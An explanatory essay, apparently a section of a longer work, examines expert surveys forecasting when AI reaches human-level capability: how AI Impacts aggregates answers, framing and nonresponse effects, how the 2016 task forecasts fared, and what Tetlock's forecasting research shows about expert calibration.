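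The AI Impacts surveys leave organisers less choice over whom to ask. AI Impacts writes to everyone who has a recent paper at certain leading venues and whose address it can find. It used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, until it added four more venues in 2023.

| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Not known | 2022 (no probability asked) |
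| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (lower bar) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The date 2047 is the year in which an average of many fitted curves reaches 50%, though people often call it the median researcher's date.

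### From three numbers to a curve

The survey has too many questions for one person, so each respondent gets a random selection. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 others answered a similar one about jobs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned the answers into a date in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

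Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

The researchers then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This gives a curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers determine its whole shape. They choose the curve that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

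error = (p₁ − f₁)² + (p₂ − f₂)² + (p₃ − f₃)²

Here the p's are the probabilities the person gave and the f's are the curve's values in the same years. Finally, the researchers take the mean of everyone's curves in each year:

F(year) = [F₁(year) + F₂(year) + … + Fₙ(year)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points of a respondent's forecast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, so the poor fits don't explain why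 the date is unstable.

### The mean and the median of the same answers

The rule for combining the curves can matter much more. In an invented example with two respondents, Carla's probability rises from zero in 2025 by five percentage points a year and Erik's by half a point, so Carla reaches 50% in 2035 and Erik in 2125. Averaging those two years gives 2080. Averaging their probabilities, as AI Impacts does, gives a 50% date of 2043, when Carla is at 91% and Erik at 9%.

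With only two people, the median probability equals the mean. Adding David, whose probability rises by one point a year, makes them differ.

| | 2035 | 2058 | 2075 | 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| David | 10% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Erik | 5% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| **Mean** | 22% | 50% | 58% | 83% |
| **Median** | 10% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

With the same answers, the mean reaches 50% in 2058 and the median in 2075. Carla's certainty raises the mean early on, while the median is always David's answer because he is always in the middle. Later the median is higher than the mean. By 2125 it is at 100%, but Erik's doubts lower the mean to 83%.

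Adamczewski found the same crossing in the real data, both for HLMI and for the automation of jobs. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so its forecast spans fewer years. In the published HLMI forecast, which uses the mean, the chance reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The two curves cross near the 50% date, so switching to the median barely changes that date, but it makes the 20% date noticeably later.

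Neither rule is clearly right. Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. Extreme answers distorted the results of other rules. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, while the median was 20, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

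Another candidate, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It combines forecasts of 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean is near 5% in both cases. But many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the group's result 0% or 100% as well.

A single curve also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average in the published charts is a confidence interval for the mean, and with thousands of answers it can be thin even when people disagree widely. Adamczewski suggests shading the middle half of the individual curves instead. With the answers about tasks and jobs pooled, that middle half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048.

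### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' answers imply later dates when they give the probability of an event by a certain year than when they name the year in which it becomes 50% likely. On average, the two methods should agree. In 2023, the fitted answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, 17 years away, when respondents named years, and at 2057, 34 years away, when they gave probabilities. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in 2016 and 2022.

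The raw answers show that curve fitting did not create this gap.

| 2023 question | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years | Median chance over a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The cause is unclear. A question that names 40 years may make a wait of 40 years seem normal, or people asked for a probability may start from a low number and not adjust it enough. The effect also appears in forecasts about ordinary jobs. For retail sales, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

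Wording can affect interview forecasts too. Ford asked for the year by which there was at least a 50% chance of general AI, the wording that produces earlier dates in the surveys. If his 18 interviewees were like the survey respondents, asking them for the probability by a given year would have pushed their average beyond 2099. His interviews can't test this because he asked everyone the same way. AI Impacts could detect the effect only because it assigned the two wordings at random.

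### Every task or every job

The gap between the table's rows is harder to accept. The second row concerns full automation of labour, which the survey defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. In the combined 2023 forecast, the probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047 and that of full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

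A job is made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what job could be left, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI. In probabilities, for any year:

chance of full automation of labour ≥ chance of HLMI

The respondents' answers imply the reverse. Different random groups answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have made the groups similar, which means most of the difference must come from the questions.

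The effect of wording troubles critics because it suggests that many respondents have no settled belief for the survey to measure. They may form an answer on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap. They say it is a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event, but they also offer other possible explanations. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the logic suggests. The HLMI question also told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about jobs did not.

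That instruction alone can't explain much of the difference. People would have to think a disruption more than 90% likely for that possibility to reduce a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the later date given for full automation of labour. Before giving that date, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. Someone who has just imagined a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The later date could be the more carefully considered one, or it could reflect one unusual occupation. AI Impacts could test for this effect by asking some respondents about all jobs without the earlier questions.

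The survey's third way of estimating a date resembles the question Robin Hanson asked researchers he met. AI Impacts asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then assumed a constant pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for full automation of labour. Hanson's conversations had implied a wait of centuries and no noticeable acceleration. In 2023, however, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

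### Which date gets repeated

Grace and colleagues report both dates in their abstract, but articles that cite the survey rarely repeat both. In a small sample of 20 articles citing the 2023 results, Adamczewski found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

Grace (2022), one of the survey's organisers, announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, giving a wait of 37 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and admitting to "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation of labour.

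Writers also mix up the surveys' definitions. Sarma and colleagues mention the 69-year gap, but describe HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's lower bar of most human professions. Under that definition a long gap would be unsurprising, because most professions could well be automated decades before the last one. The gap is puzzling because the survey question was about "every task". Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar, covering physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Many people who quote 2047 as a date for general AI have something easier in mind.

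Adamczewski pools both sets of answers, giving tasks and jobs equal weight, and takes the median. The combined chance then reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including the answers about jobs. Pooling is a useful corrective for anyone who has heard only the earlier date, although other weightings are possible and no respondent was asked the pooled question. Adamczewski suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, rather than quoting a single year.

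### Thirteen years in fifteen months

The forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same period.

Grace and colleagues found that the jump to earlier dates in 2023 was very unlikely to be chance among respondents who were asked to give years (p = 0.0001). AI Impacts had also gone from two publication venues to six, but people from the new venues held similar opinions to people from the old ones, so the change in who was asked does not appear to explain the jump.

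It is unclear whether respondents had learned enough about AI to justify a 13-year shift. The same surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. On average those dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Compared with 2016, most of the tasks that appeared in both surveys had moved later. A respondent could reasonably believe that ChatGPT was stronger evidence about general AI than about laundry. But a change of mood seems to have affected answers to the general question much more than answers to the specific ones.

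Comparing fresh samples also cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that questioned both new people and respondents from the 2016 survey. The returning respondents' combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

The newly contacted researchers held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents, and the overall 2019 forecast was 2060. The overall numbers made opinion look stable, but the people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed both times had become markedly more sceptical. Those who agree to take a second survey may not be typical, however. The 2019 respondents also expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, including an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, suggesting that forecasts for milestones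 and for general AI don't have to move together.

### Who answers the invitation

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. Critics have mostly worried about how this affects its findings on the risk of human extinction, which made the headlines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested a bias towards alarm. Under Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the commenter lilly argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

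Nonresponse can also bias the forecast dates. Suppose that half of the researchers who responded expect HLMI by 2047, but only a third of those who didn't respond do. Nonrespondents outnumber respondents by nearly six to one, so the share across the whole field is 36%. A bigger survey with the same response rate would reduce the margin of error but not this bias.

AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would predict around 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000. A larger survey of AI researchers that recruited people in similar ways had a response rate of 4%.

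The survey also tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people, typically $50 each, so that those with little interest in the subject had a reason to answer. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction.

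Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is the strongest answer to the objection that the survey attracted worried researchers, since these respondents are unlikely to have joined out of concern. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

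This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the 5%. It is less useful for judging the dates, since a person can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it, and people excited about AI may also be keen to respond. The best evidence on dates comes from comparing groups with different response rates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. Correcting for this would give their answers about a fifth more weight and make the date earlier. So the one bias in the dates that AI Impacts has been able to measure makes the published date slightly too late, which is the opposite of what critics suspected. AI Impacts can't measure whether people who reply differ in opinion from people of the same background who don't.

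### A quarter of an hour

Surveys fix who is asked, how the questions are worded and which probabilities are used, while interviews tend to leave all of these open. But an interviewer like Ford could spend an hour or more with one person, while the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes. In that time each respondent gives three numbers about HLMI and 12 about four narrow tasks, in either order, and also answers questions about AI's effects on society. Respondents probably spend a minute or two thinking about the date for general AI. If one of them misreads "every task" as "most tasks", nobody is there to notice, although AI Impacts tested its questions beforehand by having people talk through their answers.

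Researchers who are good at building AI may also have no particular talent for predicting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The survey results can't be used to identify which respondents forecast well. The questions about narrow tasks could serve as a test, since many of the predicted dates are close enough to check, but four tasks per person are too few to tell skill from luck.

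## How the survey forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, and between 24 and 52 people answered about each, which is enough to score the respondents as a group. When Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they pointed out that many of the tasks had forecast dates within ten years, so the outcomes would soon give evidence of how reliable the experts were.

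The tasks range from folding laundry as fast as a typical shop employee to writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* best-seller list. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, build a system for it in less than a year. This makes the forecasts hard to grade, because a task can be feasible for years without anyone doing it, and a lab that does it may not announce it.

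### Ten tasks done, about nine expected

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the forecasts for all 32 tasks in February 2023. He used only the median answers of respondents who had named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but the definition allows a lab a year to build the system, so he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years.

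Levermore judged that AI had done ten of the tasks, when the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% to everything. He calculated that the score would have been worse if the experts had made every wait 1.5 times as long (0.27, or 0.26 in his summary) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29). He took this as slight evidence for trusting the experts on questions that are still open.

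The survey recorded only three probabilities and their dates for each task, so Levermore had to approximate the probability at exactly five and a half years. He used the highest of the three whose date had arrived, or 10% if none had. For writing simple Python code, the experts gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so he counted the forecast as 10%, although a smooth curve would put it nearer 25%. The score comes from applying this rule to all 32 tasks.

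| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the error comes from six tasks that the rule gave a 10% chance and that AI then did: writing Python code, transcribing speech, making a new video from a different angle, answering two kinds of questions, and explaining moves in a computer game.

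The rounding, which Levermore thought was unfair to the experts, makes almost no difference to their result. Joining each task's three points with straight lines gives 0.22. The rounding matters more for the shifted dates, where his stated rule, applied to the published medians, gives 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. The experts' own dates still do best, but by less than he reported.

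A more demanding comparison is with someone who gives every task the same 30% chance. That person would have scored 0.215, compared with 0.213 for the experts. Picking 30% would have taken some luck, since nobody knew in 2016 how many tasks AI would manage. So the experts deserve credit for getting the total about right, but much less for knowing which tasks would come first.

Levermore judged the experts more favorably on this point. He reassigned their forecasts to tasks at random, got a score of 0.31, and concluded that the experts had some idea of which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A shuffle is also an easy baseline to beat, because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

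The grades are partly opinion. Levermore put a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15 around his count of ten, and said he was probably being conservative because he counted only what labs had made public. Three months after ChatGPT came out, he marked the high-school history essay as not done. Changing that one grade to done worsens the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24, about as much as lengthening every predicted wait by half.

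### Right in 2016 and wrong in 2022

In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same 32 tasks and disagreed with Levermore only about the high-school essay. He counted six tasks for which the experts' forecasts were too early and six for which they were too late. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% forecasts. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not.

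Alexander called this accuracy "mind-boggling" and was most impressed by the essay forecast of 2023. That date came from the respondents who were asked to name years. Those asked for probabilities gave the essay a 25% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2036. Researchers from the same pool, surveyed in the same weeks, were therefore exactly right when asked for years and 13 years out when asked for probabilities.

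Alexander noticed the same problem in the question about sorting unfamiliar images into classes. People who named a year put the 50% date around 2020, while people who gave probabilities put it at 2026. He also pointed out that the survey's dates for every task and for every occupation were decades apart. He suspected that many respondents, who worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, had never thought about general AI in these terms.

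In the 2022 survey, a mostly new group of experts answered the same questions, and this time their forecasts were poor. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the experts predicted and none later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given AI less than a 10% chance of succeeding by then.

AI had already done some of those tasks when the survey went out. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to do this in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. Alexander checked this by looking at five other milestones, which judges ruled that ChatGPT had met. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, so that assumption can't explain the forecasts for these milestones, which the experts expected to take between four and ten years.

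He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order. Angry Birds was again the task they expected soonest.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a task's difficulty, and would choose the same one in any year. "Six years" may mean "hard, but people are working on it". If respondents always did this, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. If they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved. The median task moved three years later, halfway between these two outcomes. The 2016 answers also fit this account, since 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years. On this view, the 2016 group were lucky that their habitual waiting times suited the next six years.

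The two surveys used the same questions, the same definition of an expert and similar recruitment, so anyone who cites the 2016 score as a reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts also has to account for the 2022 result. That result doesn't prove that the 2016 respondents had no skill, because the two groups weren't made up of exactly the same people.

### The ten-year forecasts fall due

The respondents answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so their ten-year forecasts ended in mid-2026. The number of tasks they expected AI to do by then again depends on how the question was worded. Among respondents who named years, the median forecast was at least a 50% chance within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks. Among those who gave probabilities, that was true of 16. Grace and colleagues pooled the two groups and reported 20.

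The survey's forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The survey asked when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, and the median forecast was 35 years. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported an AI model's perfect score in July on the equivalent contest for school pupils. That result alone wouldn't settle the Putnam task, because Putnam problems draw on university mathematics. But AI has since gone far beyond contest problems, which have known solutions, so we can safely count the task as done.

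The other mathematical task was to come up with theorems that top journals would publish and prove them "routinely and autonomously". The median forecast was that this would take 50 years. In June 2026, ten years after the survey, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 papers in October with solutions created by AI.

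*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) records mathematicians' astonishment. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

OpenAI's papers solved problems that people had posed, so they don't cover the part of the task about coming up with the theorems. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. A strict grader could still ask whether the models choose their own questions well enough for a top journal. The rest of the task is done. It counts as inside the ten years because the definition asks whether a lab could build the system in less than a year, and a lab that did it in October could have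 done so starting in June.

The table lists these two tasks with eight others. The years given are for a 50% chance and come from respondents who named years, while the probabilities come from the other respondents.

| Task | Median wait in 2016 | Median chance within ten years | Outcome | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 years (2019) | 70% | Done in 2019 | Alexander |
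| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 years (2020) | 90% | Missed its date; not done by mid-2023 | Alexander |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 years (2021–22) | 55% | Missed its date; not done by mid-2023 | Alexander |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 years (2023) | 25% | Done in 2023 | Alexander |
| Write simple Python code | 10 years (2026) | 50% | Done in 2021 | Alexander |
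| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 10 years (2026) | 65% | Done in 2022 | Alexander |
| Compose a US top-forty song | 10 years (2026) | 27.5% | Not done by mid-2023 | Alexander |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 years (2026) | 30% | Not done by mid-2023 | Alexander |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years (2051) | 5% | Done by 2026 | Inferred from Chen and the research results |
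| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years (2066) | 5% | Done in 2026, perhaps except for choosing the theorems | Etingof and Gerovitch |

The experts' forecasts were too late for mathematics, code and speech, and too early for laundry and Angry Birds. The laundry forecast was early by at least a year and a half, and the Angry Birds forecast by at least three years. Levermore found the same pattern in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and coding and behind them in games and robotics. The song and race forecasts were graded in 2023, three years before they came due, so those grades can't show whether the experts were right.

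Levermore's ten tasks, the essay and the two mathematical tasks bring the count of achieved tasks to 13. The true count is almost certainly higher, because there have been three more years of progress since anyone in this tally graded the other 19. The median ten-year probabilities add up to only about 13, so the respondents who gave probabilities were almost certainly too cautious. Those who named years implied 18 or 19 tasks, and may have been closer.

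### A Millennium problem 28 years early

The 2022 respondents had already moved the forecast for the Putnam mathematics task from 2051 to 2027, which was almost right, and the forecast for the theorem task from 2066 to 2037, which was still 11 years too late.

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would do something harder, such as solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems or another major open problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for solving each. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis among the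 long-standing problems that mathematicians had resolved with substantial help from AI.

That wait is suspiciously close to the "25 years or so" that Müller and Bostrom remarked on. Alexander calls the pattern "Platt's Law" and puts the usual wait at 30 years. He thinks such an answer sounds hopeful without implying that anyone knows how to build general AI. The researchers who said 2054 may have meant little more than that it is possible but hard.

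A median date also doesn't show how surprised people should be by the outcome. Someone whose 50% date is 2054 might still give a small chance to 2026, and a Brier score needs that probability. Todd did give one. He put a 7% chance on AI solving such a problem by December 2027, for a squared error of 0.86, and he calls his estimate "woefully off". He explains that he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. The survey's median date doesn't include the reasoning needed to identify a mistake like this.

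The survey dates are also hard to reconcile. A year earlier, the AI Impacts survey had given 2047 for HLMI, which includes mathematical research. Together, the two forecasts imply that machines would outdo mathematicians seven years before solving a famous problem. The samples and the methods of averaging differed, and "such as a Millennium problem" may have sounded harder than "every task" because it is more vivid. Even so, few respondents can have based both dates on a single view of where AI was going.

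### From narrow tasks to HLMI

Progress on most of the 32 graded tasks has the same cause, so they provide less evidence about the experts than 32 independent tasks would. More computing power and better training methods improved coding, transcription and question answering at the same time, and ChatGPT alone met five milestones. If progress is faster than the experts assumed, many of their dates will be too late for the same reason.

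Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related observations is worth. If n tasks have errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, they carry as much information about the average error as this number of unrelated tasks:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent tests is about three. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about eight. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a modest one would leave only a handful of independent tests. A good score for 2016 to 2022 is then mostly evidence that the respondents guessed the pace of AI well for those six years, whereas getting the HLMI date right required them to guess it for 45 years.

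A common cause also makes a single surprise more informative. Suppose that in 2016 a researcher saw a 20% chance of a fast future and an 80% chance of a slow one. In the fast future, AI has a 20% chance of proving top theorems by 2026 and a 70% chance of reaching HLMI by 2040. In the slow one, the chances are 1.25% and 10%. Altogether that makes 5% for the theorems, the survey's own figure, and 22% for HLMI by 2040. When the theorems arrive on time, the probability of the fast future rises to

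(0.2 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 80%

and the chance of HLMI by 2040 rises from 22% to 58%. These numbers are invented, and the size of the jump depends on the assumption that mathematics and everything else speed up together.

People disagree about that assumption. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic. He criticises those who now pick a new sign instead of changing their minds. The reply is that mathematics may be a special case. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn which attempts worked, but there is no such check for managing a hotel or raising a child. If that is right, the mathematics results are strong evidence about other work with checkable answers and much weaker evidence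 about HLMI.

Another reason for caution is that the date for HLMI depends on the slowest task, not the average one. In Levermore's scoring, early and late errors partly cancel, so fast progress on question answering makes up for slow progress on laundry. They don't cancel for HLMI, because AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but still folded shirts slowly would not qualify.

Levermore warned that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to decades, and had found no evidence either way. The mathematical tasks now provide a little evidence. Only four of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of 20 years or more, which makes them the most similar to the HLMI forecast. They were translating a newly discovered language from one parallel text, writing a best-seller, the Putnam competition and the theorems. AI has done the last two, 25 and 40 years earlier than the median forecasts. Both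 are mathematical, so they are closer to one observation than to two, but they are the only long-range forecasts in the survey with a clear result so far.

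## Expert calibration in politics, medicine, weather and energy

Few long-range forecasts about AI have reached their target dates, but other fields have much longer records. Researchers have compared the forecasts of political experts, doctors, meteorologists and energy specialists with what happened. Some of these experts did extremely well and others did barely better than guessing. The reasons for this difference can help us judge how far to trust anyone's date for general AI.

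### Political experts against a rule of no change

For about 20 years the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people in politics, universities, business and journalism. He published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that he asked about events both inside and outside each person's field. Every question had three possible outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

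Some accounts of the study give 28,000 predictions, while the Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. Both figures probably refer to the same forecasts, since 82,361 ratings at three per question make about 27,500 answers.

According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple formulas that always predicted more of the same. Such formulas are hard to beat because most governments survive the year and most economies grow at about their usual rate. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, Tetlock found that forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and that experts did so more than professionals from other fields. This may be because someone who has studied a country for decades can think of more ways its government could fall.

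The average covers two kinds of expert, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, and they did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, narrowly beat random guessing and sometimes the simple formulas.

Press accounts often made the results sound worse than they were. The Journal of Accountancy reported that more specialised forecasters were less likely to be right. Tetlock, as quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, wrote that knowledge reaches "diminishing marginal predictive returns" very quickly, so extra expertise soon stops helping. The experts did outperform undergraduates, so some knowledge helped.

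In the passage that Menand quotes, Tetlock says that experts in demand were more overconfident than their less visible colleagues. This is a narrower claim than "More famous = less accurate", a line in Fortune's review of the book, Colvin's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), because an overconfident expert can still pick the likelier outcome. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US election, and the most overconfident gave her 95% to 98%. Both groups favoured Clinton, who lost, but on that question the best experts' Brier score is 0.49 and the most overconfident experts' scores are between 0.90 and 0.96.

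Tetlock says in the same interview that diffidence is the wrong strategy for experts who want media attention. Confident experts may get more invitations, or experts may grow confident from being asked so often. Either way, people who read interviews are hearing from experts who are more confident than the rest of their profession.

### What helped in the intelligence tournament

Tetlock's book left open whether anyone could learn to do better. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, which produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports how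 the project tested several methods on its volunteers.

Anyone with a bachelor's degree could join after about two hours of tests, and 2,246 people started the first year. Over two years, they forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts until it closed.

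The organisers randomly assigned most volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training in probability or none. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. At the end of the first year, the organisers put the top 2%, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, in five teams of their own.

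The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs, to match the rest of this comparison.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
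| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by 8%, teamwork without training cut it by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' error was 32% below that of the trained teams. They were about as accurate in a question's first week as trained individuals were in its last. People chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages are not a perfectly fair comparison, but the groups finished in the same order when Mellers and colleagues corrected for this.

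The superforecasters' advantage has several possible causes. They were already good forecasters, they worked with other good forecasters, and they tried much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Nobody assigned average forecasters to elite teams, so the tournament does not show how much each cause contributed.

The top 2%'s scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been merely luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports this result two years in a row. Working in elite teams could have hidden some falling back, since teamwork improves scores. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also describes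 forecasting skill as surprisingly consistent over time. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted this skill. A track record is therefore informative on questions like these.

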